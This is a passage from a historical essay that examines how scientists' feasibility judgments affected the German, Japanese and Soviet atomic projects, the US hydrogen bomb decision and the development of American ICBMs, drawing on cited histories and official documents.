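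Walker has also argued that by the summer of 1942 nobody in Britain or the United States fully understood bomb physics either. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of the book, objects that the British and American reports of 1940 and 1941 had already covered critical mass, yield, triggering and premature detonation. Reed is hardly neutral, because he later wrote the 2026 paper with Popp and de Klerk, but he is right about the reports. They described a weapon for British and American officials to consider and estimated the plant required, the cost and the date, which no known German document did.

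It is less clear that such a document would have changed Germany's decision. Even the MAUD Committee, which was too optimistic about almost everything, allowed 29 months for a first bomb, far too long to pass a nine-month test. A German memorandum would have had to come much earlier. A committee that started work in the summer of 1940 and took as long as MAUD would have reported in the autumn of 1941, just before the army cut its long-term research. Until then, German officials expected to win without a new weapon. Frisch and Peierls wrote as refugees who feared a German bomb, and no German physicist had a comparable reason for urgency in 1940.

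Popp and de Klerk went further in 2023, suggesting that the scientists and even Ordnance deliberately avoided any success that might lead politicians to order a bomb. One of their examples is an experiment that Harteck planned in the spring of 1940. He borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice to slow the neutrons and asked for all the available uranium. Heisenberg and Kurt Diebner, who managed the project for Ordnance, sent him only 185 kilograms of uranium oxide. A recent calculation suggests that 12 to 20 tonnes would have produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Heisenberg said after the war that he had opposed the experiment.

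Deliberate avoidance would explain much, but Popp and de Klerk admit they cannot prove it, since no internal Ordnance papers survive. Heisenberg also had obvious reasons after 1945 to present himself as reluctant. Walker finds from the wartime records that Heisenberg did nothing to delay the work, and the 2026 paper treats the physicists' motives as a matter for speculation.

### Could Germany have afforded a bomb?

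Popp and colleagues compare the American plants with the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany did choose to build. The table converts their figures at the 1940 rate they give, 2.5 marks to the dollar.

| Project | Cost | In marks | Compared with the V-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German uranium project | 10 million marks | 10 million | 1/200 |
| V-2 rocket | 2 billion marks | 2 billion | 1 |
| Hanford, the American plutonium works | $390 million | about 1 billion | about half |
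| Oak Ridge, the American uranium-separation complex | $1.2 billion | 3 billion | one and a half times |

The paper's claim that Oak Ridge cost three times as much as the V-2 contradicts its own figure for Hanford. Oak Ridge cost three times as much as Hanford. With that correction, a German uranium bomb looks less absurd financially, though still very expensive. Electricity would not have ruled it out either, since Oak Ridge used nearly 1% of American electricity output by the end of the war, equivalent to about 3% of Germany's in 1943. The better objections are that Allied bombers could hardly have missed such a complex, and that German engineers had no isotope separation method that worked on an industrial scale. They had given up on thermal diffusion in 1941 and never got their centrifuges beyond the experimental stage.

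Germany had the means for a plutonium programme but not the time. The V-2 programme used about 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers, a third of whom died. Popp and colleagues take 60,000 as the most workers a German bomb project could have had. By comparison, the construction camp at Hanford, the American plutonium site, housed 45,000 people at one point.

A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, so a 100-megawatt reactor would have needed 80 days to make enough for one bomb. The first American heavy-water reactor held 6,300 kilograms of heavy water but ran at only 0.3 megawatts, so it would have needed more than 70 years. Heisenberg's last experiment, in the spring of 1945, used 1,400 kilograms of heavy water and never sustained a chain reaction. The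 Germans would also have had to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel, probably underground, and develop a way to compress it fast enough to explode.

To affect the war, Germany would have needed several bombs before the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. Popp and colleagues conclude that a few plutonium bombs were conceivable, with a very low probability, if Germany had met no major delays and had started a well-organised project by about the middle of 1940, when its scientists first learned that the new element existed. The opportunity had gone by the time of the 1942 review, so Ordnance was right that it could not have a bomb in time, though it was wrong to think that nobody else could.

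Popp and colleagues also write that Speer started the V-2 programme only after he had given up on the bomb, which would mean that the bomb's poor prospects freed resources for the rocket. Their only source for this is Speer's memoirs. The army had been developing the rocket since the 1930s, so at most Speer could have decided in 1942 to put it into production. It is unproven that he did so because of the bomb.

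The scientists' doubts about timing contributed to Germany's decision by giving Ordnance its reason for letting the project go. Emil Leeb, the general in charge, wrote after the war that his office had not expected a usable bomb with the research resources it had. But the military situation accounted for much of the decision, first because it made a new weapon seem unnecessary and later because it ruled out any project that would take a long time. Spending was small both before and after the review.

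### Japan: ten years

The Japanese army and navy disliked each other and worked on uranium separately. The National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016) traces the army's effort to a report of October 1940, which judged that Japan could build a bomb but might struggle to find uranium. In April 1941 the army authorised research at the laboratory of Yoshio Nishina, a physicist who had studied under Bohr. Nishina's team initially concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but not technically feasible. The officer who dealt with Nishina had trouble with the theory, and when told that a bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium, he asked why they should not use 10 kilograms of ordinary explosive instead.

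The Japanese navy set up a committee under Captain Yoji Ito, with Nishina among its members, which met several times between July 1942 and March 1943. It concluded that the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither the Americans nor the Germans could finish one during the war. It estimated that Japan would need ten years. The committee then disbanded, and Ito turned to radar and other electronic weapons.

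Although this feasibility judgment was clear and included a date, it did not stop the research. The army continued to fund Nishina, whose team tried to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion until Allied bombs destroyed the apparatus in April 1945. Another part of the navy began its own project in 1942–43 under Bunsaku Arakatsu at Kyoto, who worked on centrifuges and initially received less than $80,000. Expeditions as far as Mongolia and Burma found no useful ore, and in 1945 Allied forces captured a German submarine carrying uranium to Japan.

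The committee's pessimism may have determined what Ito did for the rest of the war, but it had no visible effect on whether Japan committed to a bomb. Funding was already low, two projects continued despite the committee's report, and Japan would still have lacked uranium if the report had been more hopeful. Nishina may also have had his own reasons for continuing, since some historians suspect he used the army's interest in weapons to fund his cyclotrons.

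### The Soviet Union: good information and few people

Soviet physicists worked out independently that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons. They had an official nuclear programme from 1939, but it lost priority when Germany invaded in June 1941. In 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that scientists abroad had stopped publishing on fission and were not citing his discovery that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. He concluded that the Americans must be working on fission in secret (Wellerstein, 2013, *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*). The programme revived, but in 1943 it still had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

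According to Ord, spying helped the small group of Soviet physicists in two ways. They learned about plutonium and its use in a bomb, which they had not worked out on their own. They also corrected their mistaken judgment that a reactor could not run on natural uranium. In their 1940 calculations, they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and the material that slows the neutrons. In 1943 spies reported that the British and Americans were working on reactors with natural uranium. The Soviet physicists then reconsidered the layout and almost immediately found that lumps of uranium spaced out in a lattice would work.

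The Soviets had better information about feasibility than the Germans or Japanese because it came from the programme that was succeeding. It helped revive Soviet research and changed its direction. But the country was fighting an invasion, and in 1943 its scientists had only a couple of tonnes of uranium, while a graphite reactor needed about 50. The Soviet state did not fully commit until after Hiroshima.

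### How the Allies misread Germany

German Army Ordnance and the Japanese navy could not see how to build a bomb in time, so they seem to have assumed that the Americans could not either. Allied scientists had found a way to build one and knew how able their former colleagues in Germany were, so they wrongly assumed that the Germans had found it too.

Eugene Wigner, who had helped to prompt Einstein's letter, warned that Germany might build a 100-megawatt reactor and complete six plutonium bombs before the end of 1942. At a rate of one bomb every 80 days, the reactor would have had to be running at full power by September 1941. But the Germans first measured an increase in neutrons, of about 1%, in an experiment at Leipzig in the spring of 1942. Wigner had estimated what the Germans could have done if they had made every choice correctly from the start, and did not consider whether anyone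 in Germany had decided to do it.

The little direct intelligence that arrived was alarming. In April 1941 the émigré physicist Rudolf Ladenburg passed on a message from Berlin to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee. It warned that many German physicists were working intensively on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg, that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work, and that the Americans should hurry. Walker's documents suggest that the physicists were not working intensively and that Heisenberg was not trying to delay them. Ord finds it puzzling that Britain and the United States did so little to spy on the German programme when they had started their own largely out of fear of Germany.

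German wartime publications gave scientists abroad evidence that Germany had no crash programme to build a bomb. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, many of them by scientists a bomb project would have needed. Heisenberg published a book on cosmic rays in 1943, from which Soviet scientists concluded that Germany was not working on a bomb. Peierls went through the German literature for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. In August 1942, a month before General Groves took over the American project, Peierls and the physicist Klaus Fuchs reported that recent German papers touching on the subject were mostly of minor importance.

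None of this could prove that there was no secret project. When Fuchs examined a German paper on isotope separation in late 1941, he thought it had little practical value but conceded that it might be a "blind". In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, read a German paper on the half-life of uranium-238 that made the Germans look very far behind. He too warned that the ignorance might be feigned. The caution was sensible, because wrongly trusting the journals could have meant facing a German bomb without an answer to it. But faking the whole pattern would have been much harder than planting one misleading paper, because dozens of leading physicists would have had to keep producing real research on other subjects.

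The Germans had similar evidence about the Americans but inferred less from it. British and American journals had stopped publishing on fission, the clue Flerov had noticed, but Heisenberg and his colleagues still believed they were ahead. In early 1945 the Germans sent a message to a radio station that the FBI was secretly running, asking where the Americans were making their heavy water. By then the Hanford reactors, which used graphite instead, were producing plutonium.

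## Did the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb slow it down?

In October 1949 a committee of scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons, judged that a hydrogen bomb would probably work and recommended against building it. Three months later, President Harry Truman ordered the work to continue. Supporters of the bomb accused the committee's chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, of delaying it, and in 1954 he lost his security clearance.

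A hydrogen bomb uses fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. The main fuel in the early designs, known as the Super, was deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is cheap to separate from water. Deuterium fuses only at hundreds of millions of degrees, so the designers planned to ignite it with an atomic bomb. They would then be able to make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium.

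### Optimism without money

Physicists had been hopeful about the Super for years. In October 1944 Edward Teller, its most persistent supporter, reported that it would probably become feasible "a relatively short time" after the first atomic bomb. In May 1945 Oppenheimer told officials that it would take at least three years.

These judgments brought in very little money or staff. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' debate, cites Teller's own count of three senior physicists who worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949. Together they spent about eleven months on it. In August 1949 Teller put the Super last on a list of subjects for a weapons meeting.

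A few weeks later, an American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test, which came sooner than officials had expected. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, called for an effort on the scale of the wartime project if necessary. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez warned Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. They reasoned that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an authority on light elements, and that a country unable to match America's output of atomic bombs had every reason to try for something bigger. Like Wigner's wartime estimate of German progress, their warning was based on what a rival could do, without direct evidence that it was doing it.

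### The committee's report

The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out programme, and eight of the nine met in Washington at the end of October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It declined to give odds for any particular design. It said theory could not settle the question and no experiment short of a full test would add much. The design was so vague that the committee could not offer "anything like a cost estimate".

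No member of the advisory committee endorsed a high-priority programme. Six, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, signed an annex that recommended never building the hydrogen bomb, arguing that its danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They thought it might become a weapon of genocide, and that America's atomic bombs would be an adequate reply to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a second annex calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and believed that existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

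The advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb but supported other nuclear weapons. In the same report, they asked for more atomic bombs for battlefield use and backed the "booster", an atomic bomb with a little fusion fuel inside.

McMahon suspected that moral horror had influenced the technical estimate. He wrote to Truman that the five-year figure seemed meant to reduce urgency, and that success was highly probable, perhaps by early 1952, for $200 million or $300 million. The surviving letters are evidence against his suspicion. The committee gave the Super better odds than some of the weapon's critics did in private. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had told Conant that he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work at all. Robert Serber, a leading theorist who attended part of the meeting, already believed that the existing design would never work, and was relieved that nobody asked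 him about it.

The commission adopted much the same estimate as its advisers. Its chairman sent Truman a memorandum in November, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), in which all five commissioners accepted that the chance of success was better than even and that development would probably take at least three years. They split three to two against going ahead. Strauss began his case for the bomb with the same odds in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949). He had asked for the programme three weeks before the advisers met, so he was using their estimate to justify a choice he had already made.

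### Truman's decision

The military wanted the bomb mainly because the Soviet Union might get it. In *The United States Military Position* (1949), the Joint Chiefs of Staff called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable" and wrote that the country had to find out whether the weapon was feasible. They saw the uncertainty that made the advisers hesitate as a reason to spend money. In January 1950 they estimated that developing one weapon to settle the question would cost $100 million to $200 million. Truman said their paper "made a lot of sense".

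Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had asked Oppenheimer for his views but found them unconvincing. He wondered how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950 Acheson, a reluctant Lilienthal and the defence secretary took a joint recommendation to the president, who approved it in seven minutes. Congress was also pressing for the bomb, and Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable by then.

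Truman (1950) instructed the commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon (a hydrogen bomb) was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department. He did not formally order a bomb, and in public he said only that work would continue, but newspapers reported an order to build, according to an article in The New York Review of Books. The newspapers were close to right, because the only conclusive experiment was to build the device and explode it, so finding out whether the bomb was feasible meant paying for most of a full attempt. During the war, by contrast, officials could pay for a model separation plant before paying for a full one.

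The day after his announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. According to *The H-Bomb Delay*, a later article in *Time*, Acheson's group discussed Fuchs before it voted. Galison and Bernstein find no evidence from the time that its members knew about him, and considerable evidence that they did not. But fear of what Fuchs had passed on was one reason that, on 10 March, Truman secretly approved preparations for producing hydrogen bombs, before anybody had shown that one would work. Another was a gloomy new study of what atomic bombing could achieve.

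The order of 10 March is the clearest commitment. That year the staff of McMahon's own committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, still described the hydrogen bomb with the words "if it can be made to work".

### Why the first design failed

Within months, calculations indicated that the Super was unlikely to work. Its designers had planned to heat part of a mass of deuterium with an atomic bomb and let the burning spread through the rest. But the electrons in very hot deuterium quickly pass energy to the surrounding radiation, which escapes, and the fuel cools before enough of it has fused. Physicists at Los Alamos had worried about this since 1944.

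To make the deuterium easier to ignite, the bomb's designers planned to add tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen that ignites at a lower temperature. But tritium has to be made in reactors, which could otherwise be making plutonium for atomic bombs. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam showed how hard the fuel would be to ignite, and estimates of the tritium required rose steeply. Ulam and Fermi then found that even if the deuterium ignited, the reaction would probably die out.

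The rising need for tritium made the hydrogen bomb a worse use of material and reactor time. In December 1949 Lee DuBridge, a member of the advisory committee, estimated that a Super with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would destroy only about 100 times the area, because area grows with the two-thirds power of energy. He thought about thirty atomic bombs would do the same job against real targets, and that the material and reactor time for one Super could make eight. So even DuBridge, who opposed the Super, thought it would do somewhat more damage for the resources it used. By November 1950 Gordon Dean, the commission's new chairman, was telling Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary ones. On DuBridge's figures, the country would have lost three to five times as much destructive power as it gained.

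The government kept supporting the hydrogen bomb despite its advisers' doubts. Around the end of 1950, a panel under Oppenheimer advised that the hydrogen bomb was unlikely within five years and that Los Alamos should concentrate on atomic bombs, which the Korean War had made more urgent. Most theorists there did leave the hydrogen bomb for a time to prepare a test of the booster. But Truman's orders to pursue the hydrogen bomb remained in force, and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to pay for a second group of bomb theorists, which the physicist John Wheeler set up at Princeton in 1951.

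### Compression

In early 1951 Ulam took a new idea to Teller, who combined it with work of his own. Their report of 9 March proposed using an atomic bomb to squeeze the fusion fuel instead of simply heating it. Nuclei in compressed fuel are closer together and collide far more often, so a much larger share can fuse before the energy escapes. Teller proposed squeezing the fuel with the bomb's X-rays, which reach it before the blast can scatter it.

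In June the commissioners, their advisers and the weapon designers met at Princeton to consider the new design. Teller recalled that Oppenheimer "warmly supported" it. In the 1954 hearing on his loyalty, Oppenheimer said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked, as they had with the atomic bomb.

People often quote this as a confession that Oppenheimer dropped a moral objection because the physics was elegant. It probably describes the mood of 1951 accurately, but he said it while defending himself against the charge of obstructing the bomb, which gave him a reason to stress how readily he had changed his mind. Other advisers had other motives. Hans Bethe had refused to work on the Super because he thought it morally wrong. He began consulting on it after war broke out in Korea, while hoping that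 it would prove impossible. Once the new design looked workable, he expected the Soviet Union to find a workable design too and joined the project in earnest.

Oppenheimer's opposition continued after 1951. The following spring, Acheson set up a panel on arms control. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), its members included Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, who had taken the case for the atomic bomb to Roosevelt, and Allen Dulles of the CIA. The panel proposed postponing the first full-scale test, due that autumn, and seeking a ban on all such tests. Since nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb would work without testing it, a ban might have stopped both countries from developing one. The panel found no support in Washington. Truman wanted to delay the test a few days, until after the presidential election, but gave up when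 the commission's advisers told him that even this would be too wasteful.

The device, code-named Mike, was the size of a house and exploded in November 1952. In March 1954 the United States tested a version that an aircraft could carry, and lighter warheads later made long-range missiles more attractive.

| Who judged, and when | Forecast |
|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee, October 1949 | Better than even chance within five years |
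| Atomic Energy Commission, November 1949 | Better than even chance, probably in no less than three years |
| McMahon, November 1949 | Highly probable, perhaps by early 1952 |
| Oppenheimer's panel, around the end of 1950 | Unlikely within five years |
| What happened | First device after three years, a bomb for aircraft after four years and four months |

The committee's 1949 forecast was right, although the design it had in mind was useless. The 1950 panel knew much more but made a worse forecast, because it judged the only design available and a new one appeared within about three months.

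### Did the doubts cost time?

Teller testified at Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing that the United States could have had the hydrogen bomb about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had given the work his moral support in 1945. Oppenheimer did turn against the hydrogen bomb after Hiroshima, and little happened for years afterwards. But by 1947 he reluctantly supported it again, and Teller himself spent only about two months of the next two years working on it.

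The evidence of harm is stronger for 1950. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, could not get the theorists he needed. He complained that the lack of enthusiasm among men like Oppenheimer and Bethe was influencing others, and thought that the physicist Julian Schwinger might come if Conant gave a sign of approval. Richard Feynman refused. Bradbury called Oppenheimer "neutral", although Oppenheimer later helped Wheeler with the Princeton group.

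Whether more theorists would have found the answer sooner depends on how the discovery came about. Bethe argued in 1952 that it came from a series of accidents, and that the 1950 calculations would have led almost anyone else to give up. On that view, extra staff would have made no difference. Teller described the idea as a natural outgrowth of earlier work, which more people would have reached sooner. Galison and Bernstein note the irony that Oppenheimer's defenders praised Teller's genius while Teller played it down, since each account suited the case of the person giving it. Still, thirteen months passed between Truman's announcement and the new design, and a larger group would probably have found the flaws in the old design faster. The advisers may therefore have delayed the project by some months, but a delay of four years is not credible.

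The advisers' opposition had no visible effect on whether the United States committed to the hydrogen bomb, and it delayed the decision by three months at most. Their technical estimate did not cause the commitment either, since equally hopeful judgments had been on file since 1944. The new factors were the Soviet atomic test and the belief that Soviet scientists could also build a hydrogen bomb. Feasibility may still have mattered, because every official who argued for the bomb assumed that it had a fair chance of working, and a unanimous finding in 1949 that it could not work might have kept the effort small. The closest test of this came in 1950, when the programme survived bad technical results, but by then Truman had already announced his decision and the country was at war in Korea.

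Lawrence and Alvarez were wrong to fear that the Soviet Union was ahead. It tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953 and its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, twenty months after the American one. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory that Teller had lobbied for, later argued from this gap that the United States may have missed a chance to prevent the race. Soviet accounts give no sign that Stalin's government hesitated, so the Soviet Union might not have matched American restraint. But the gap means that the United States could have lost several months to its advisers' doubts and still tested a true hydrogen bomb first.

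## Did scientific doubt delay long-range rockets?

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight, then coasts along a high arc and falls on its target. Germany fired the first ones at cities in 1944. In 1957 the Soviet Union and the United States both began testing intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), with a range of about 5,000 miles. For nearly nine years after the war, the American government spent little on such missiles. During that time Vannevar Bush, who had taken the case for the atomic bomb to Roosevelt, argued publicly against them, but his doubts contributed much less to the delay than tight budgets and heavy warheads did.

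### What the V-2 bought

The German army had paid for rocket research since the early 1930s. Its V-2, which first flew successfully in October 1942, could carry a one-tonne warhead 320 kilometres. Hitler was lukewarm until July 1943, when he gave the rocket top priority after the engineers used a film of a launch to show him that it worked.

*United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) puts the cost at roughly half a billion dollars. That matches the 2 billion marks given earlier if a dollar is worth four marks rather than 2.5. Germany fired about 3,200 V-2s, mostly at London and Antwerp, and killed about 5,000 people. Far more prisoners died building the rockets. All the rockets together carried less explosive than British bombers dropped on Dortmund on one day in March 1945. Including development, each tonne cost about $156,000 to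 deliver, about twelve times what the American Academy panel had allowed in 1941 for a ton dropped by aircraft.

The engineers' confidence helped secure the funding, as did the army's wish for a long-range weapon of its own. The engineers were right that the rocket would fly, but it was a very poor use of the money.

### The British argue over whether it exists

In the spring of 1943, British intelligence collected reports and photographs of a large rocket at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann), who had recommended the atomic bomb to Churchill two years earlier, suspected that the rocket was a hoax to hide some other weapon, perhaps a pilotless aircraft. British rocket experts mostly knew solid fuels, and a solid-fuel rocket with the range and the warhead of several tons that they imagined would have been absurdly large. They had given too little thought to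 liquid fuel.

On 29 June ministers heard Cherwell's doubts and the opposing case from R. V. Jones, a young physicist in air intelligence. They decided to bomb Peenemünde, and nearly 600 aircraft attacked it on the night of 17 August. The government also planned shelters and evacuations. Cherwell was still sceptical that autumn, but his doubts had no visible effect on these preparations. Acting on a false alarm would have done far less harm than ignoring a real rocket. Cherwell was partly right, because a pilotless aircraft, the V-1, reached London three months before the V-2.

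### Bush against the long-range missile

In November 1945 General Henry Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, urged the development of long-range ballistic missiles. On 3 December Vannevar Bush told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years". A few months earlier he had told military planners that a rocket like the V-2 might never fly more than 1,000 miles. Other scientists disagreed. Leo Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey spoke favourably at the same hearings about missiles with atomic warheads.

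By 1949, when Bush published *Modern Arms and Free Men*, he was arguing mainly that long-range rockets were not worth building. He conceded that larger or multistage rockets could fly further, but called their cost "astronomical". As long as atomic bombs were scarce, he wrote, nobody would trust them to a "highly complex and possibly erratic carrier of inherently low precision". According to a passage quoted in Perry's *Origins of the USAF Space Program* (1962), if the United States used ballistic missiles in quantity, "we would be economically exhausted long before the enemy". Bush also thought that a totalitarian state was badly suited to pioneering work, so he had little fear that the Soviet Union would develop such missiles first.

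Bush was wrong about the 1,000-mile limit and about the Soviet Union. His forecast of "many years" was more accurate, since the first ICBM flew nearly twelve years later. His argument about cost was sound for the bombs of 1949, but it depended on their being scarce and limited in power, and bombs soon became more plentiful and powerful.

Bush was also in a position to act on his opinion. He chaired the boards that coordinated military research from 1946 to 1948, and advised the defence secretary that long-range strategic missiles would be a waste. Gainor thinks Bush's influence cannot be discounted, because money was so short that he needed to do little more than state his objections. But the armed services largely ignored his boards, and Bush later complained that "we really had no authority whatever over anything".

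### Why the MX-774 lost its money

In 1946 the Army Air Forces were running 28 missile projects. For one of these, the MX-774, they gave the aircraft company Convair $1.4 million to study two long-range missiles, including a ballistic rocket. That December, budget cuts reduced missile funding for the year from $29 million to $13 million. By March the planners had cancelled eleven projects and told Convair to make one year's money last for two.

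In May 1947 General Benjamin Chidlaw ordered further cuts. He dropped the 5,000-mile rocket because it "does not promise any tangible results in the next 8 to 10 years". In an attached report, his staff added that the rocket's alcohol fuel was too weak, so even a two-stage version would reach only 1,500 miles, and that very little was known about how to keep a warhead from burning up as it fell back into the atmosphere. Support ended on 1 July, although Convair used its remaining funds to launch three small test rockets in 1948.

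Chidlaw's forecast was accurate. Convair's ICBM, the Atlas, first flew ten years and one month after his order. In March 1947 General Ira Eaker told Congress that a 5,000-mile missile would take five years and cost $250 million a year, or $1.25 billion in all. The expected cost of development had hardly changed by 1954, when the Air Force accepted a $1.5 billion plan. However, a 1947 missile would have carried a much less useful warhead.

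The Air Force kept two winged missiles, the Snark and the Navaho. Their jet engines would take oxygen from the air, so the missiles would not need to carry it. They could correct their course all the way to the target, whereas a ballistic missile is aimed early in flight, like a shell. The historian John Lonnquest suggests that the Air Force also favored winged missiles because a rocket without wings looked like artillery, which would have strengthened the Army's claim to control it.

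Doubts about ballistic rockets moved some funding to winged missiles, which were a worse design. Snark served for about two years and Navaho never entered service, although engines developed for Navaho went into Atlas.

A shortage of money forced the Air Force to cut something in 1947, and its engineers' doubts determined what it cut. Bush's doubts had no visible effect on the decision. The Air Force had worked out for itself the technical and financial reasons in the order and the staff report.

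### How a better bomb rescued a poor missile

The warhead determines how large a missile must be and how accurately it must fly. The speed that a rocket gains is

v = u × ln(m₀/m₁),

where u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with full tanks and m₁ is its mass with empty ones. An ICBM has to reach about 7 kilometres a second. If its exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres a second, m₀ must be at least ten times m₁, even before allowing for gravity and air resistance. Tanks and engines take up most of the remaining tenth, so each extra kilogram of warhead requires a great deal of extra rocket.

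In January 1951, with money from the Korean War budget, the Air Force paid Convair $500,000 to resume studying long-range rockets. According to Neufeld (1990), an official Air Force historian, the missile had to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles and land within 1,500 feet of the target half the time. General Bernard Schriever, who later ran the programme, estimated that a missile designed in 1951 would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines. Atlas, designed for a warhead of about 1,500 pounds, weighed a quarter as much and needed three.

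The accuracy requirement, to land within 1,500 feet of the target, was just as demanding. Near maximum range, a speed error of 30 centimetres a second when the engines stop moves the point of impact by about a mile, so the guidance system would have had to control the missile's speed to about one part in 90,000. Maps were another problem. In 1947 General Earle Partridge said that surveyors could locate very few places in Russia to within a quarter of a mile, relative to a point 4,000 miles away. An error of that size, 1,320 feet, could have used up nearly the whole allowance.

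The hydrogen bomb, which American designers had made workable by 1952, eased both problems. In March 1953 Edward Teller and the mathematician John von Neumann told the Air Force's scientific advisers to expect a one-megaton bomb weighing less than a ton by 1960. It would be about fifty times as powerful as the atomic warhead then planned for Atlas. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so the new bomb could land 3.7 times as far from its target and do the same damage. That would relax the accuracy requirement from 1,500 feet to about 5,500 feet, or 0.9 nautical miles.

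In 1954 a committee under von Neumann relaxed the accuracy requirement much further, allowing misses of at least two nautical miles, and probably three. That same week Bruno Augenstein, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force research institute, proposed only 3,000 feet. The more powerful bomb therefore explains only part of the committee's change. The original requirement of 1,500 feet had probably been too strict even for the old warhead, because the Hiroshima bomb flattened most buildings within about a mile and a missile aimed at a city did not need to land so close. Donald MacKenzie suggests that the 1,500-foot figure came from the accuracy of bombers, though he admits he has no evidence.

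The heat problem had a separate solution. Engineers had expected a slender, pointed warhead to pass through the atmosphere most easily, but the points melted in tests. In 1952 H. Julian Allen, at a government aeronautics laboratory in California, found that a blunt nose pushes a shock wave ahead of it, which carries much of the heat away. A blunt warhead slows sooner and drifts further in the wind, but a looser accuracy requirement made this acceptable. In 1957 Hugh Dryden, who ran the government's aeronautics research, said that Allen's discovery and the light hydrogen bomb had together turned the missile from "a practical impossibility to a virtual certainty".

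### The von Neumann committee

Schriever heard the March 1953 forecast and visited von Neumann in Princeton that May to confirm it. He told Trevor Gardner, the official in charge of Air Force research, who made the same trip within two weeks. In October Gardner set up a committee of eleven scientists and engineers under von Neumann to review the long-range missiles.

Gardner had already called for a faster missile programme and later said that he chose members who could influence sceptical officers. Two members, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, owned the company that provided the committee's technical support and later directed the engineering of Atlas. The committee was therefore unlikely to tell Gardner that an ICBM would not work.

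The committee reported on 10 February 1954. It wanted a new organisation to take over management of Atlas from Convair, and thought the missile could be operational within six to eight years. To justify the urgency, the members wrote that a Soviet lead "certainly cannot be ruled out", but admitted they had too little intelligence to estimate Soviet progress. Von Neumann's draft had described the danger in stronger terms, but the other members toned it down.

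On 19 March the Air Force secretary ordered the service to proceed with Gardner's plan, and on 14 May Atlas received the Air Force's highest development priority. President Eisenhower made ICBMs a top national priority in 1955.

| Who judged, and when | Forecast for a long-range missile |
|---|---|
| Bush, December 1945 | Impossible for many years |
| Eaker, March 1947 | Five years with an effort like the atomic bomb's, but not the main weapon for about 15 |
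| Chidlaw, May 1947 | No tangible results for 8 to 10 years |
| Partridge, October 1947 | 15 to 20 years, even with the greatest effort |
| Von Neumann committee, February 1954 | Operational in six to eight years |
| What happened | Atlas flew in 1957, went on duty in 1959 and was fully deployed in 1962 |

The forecasts differ less than they seem to, because they were based on different amounts of effort. Eaker assumed a crash programme when he forecast five years. Atlas received roughly that after 1954 and went on duty five and a half years later.

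Von Neumann's forecast of a light warhead contributed to the American commitment by persuading Gardner and Schriever, who pushed Atlas through, but most of the credit belongs to a complementary invention, the bomb itself. On 1 March 1954, between the report of Gardner's committee and the order to proceed, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb that needed no heavy refrigeration equipment and was nearly three times as powerful as predicted. Even without von Neumann's forecast, that test would probably have led the Air Force to the same decision within a year or so. The committee mainly gave Gardner and Schriever a justification for a choice they had already made, though it also helped them win over the rest of the Air Force.

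### Bomber pilots or heavy warheads?

Edmund Beard argued in *Developing the ICBM* (1976) that the United States could have had an ICBM "considerably earlier" if the Air Force had not been so attached to piloted bombers. He called the light hydrogen bomb a "false issue", because atomic bombs were becoming lighter and somewhat more powerful by 1948. Gainor replies that atomic warheads were still too weak for the inaccurate missiles of the time and that the engineering problems were real. He adds that the Air Force was already struggling to build jet bombers that could reach the Soviet Union.

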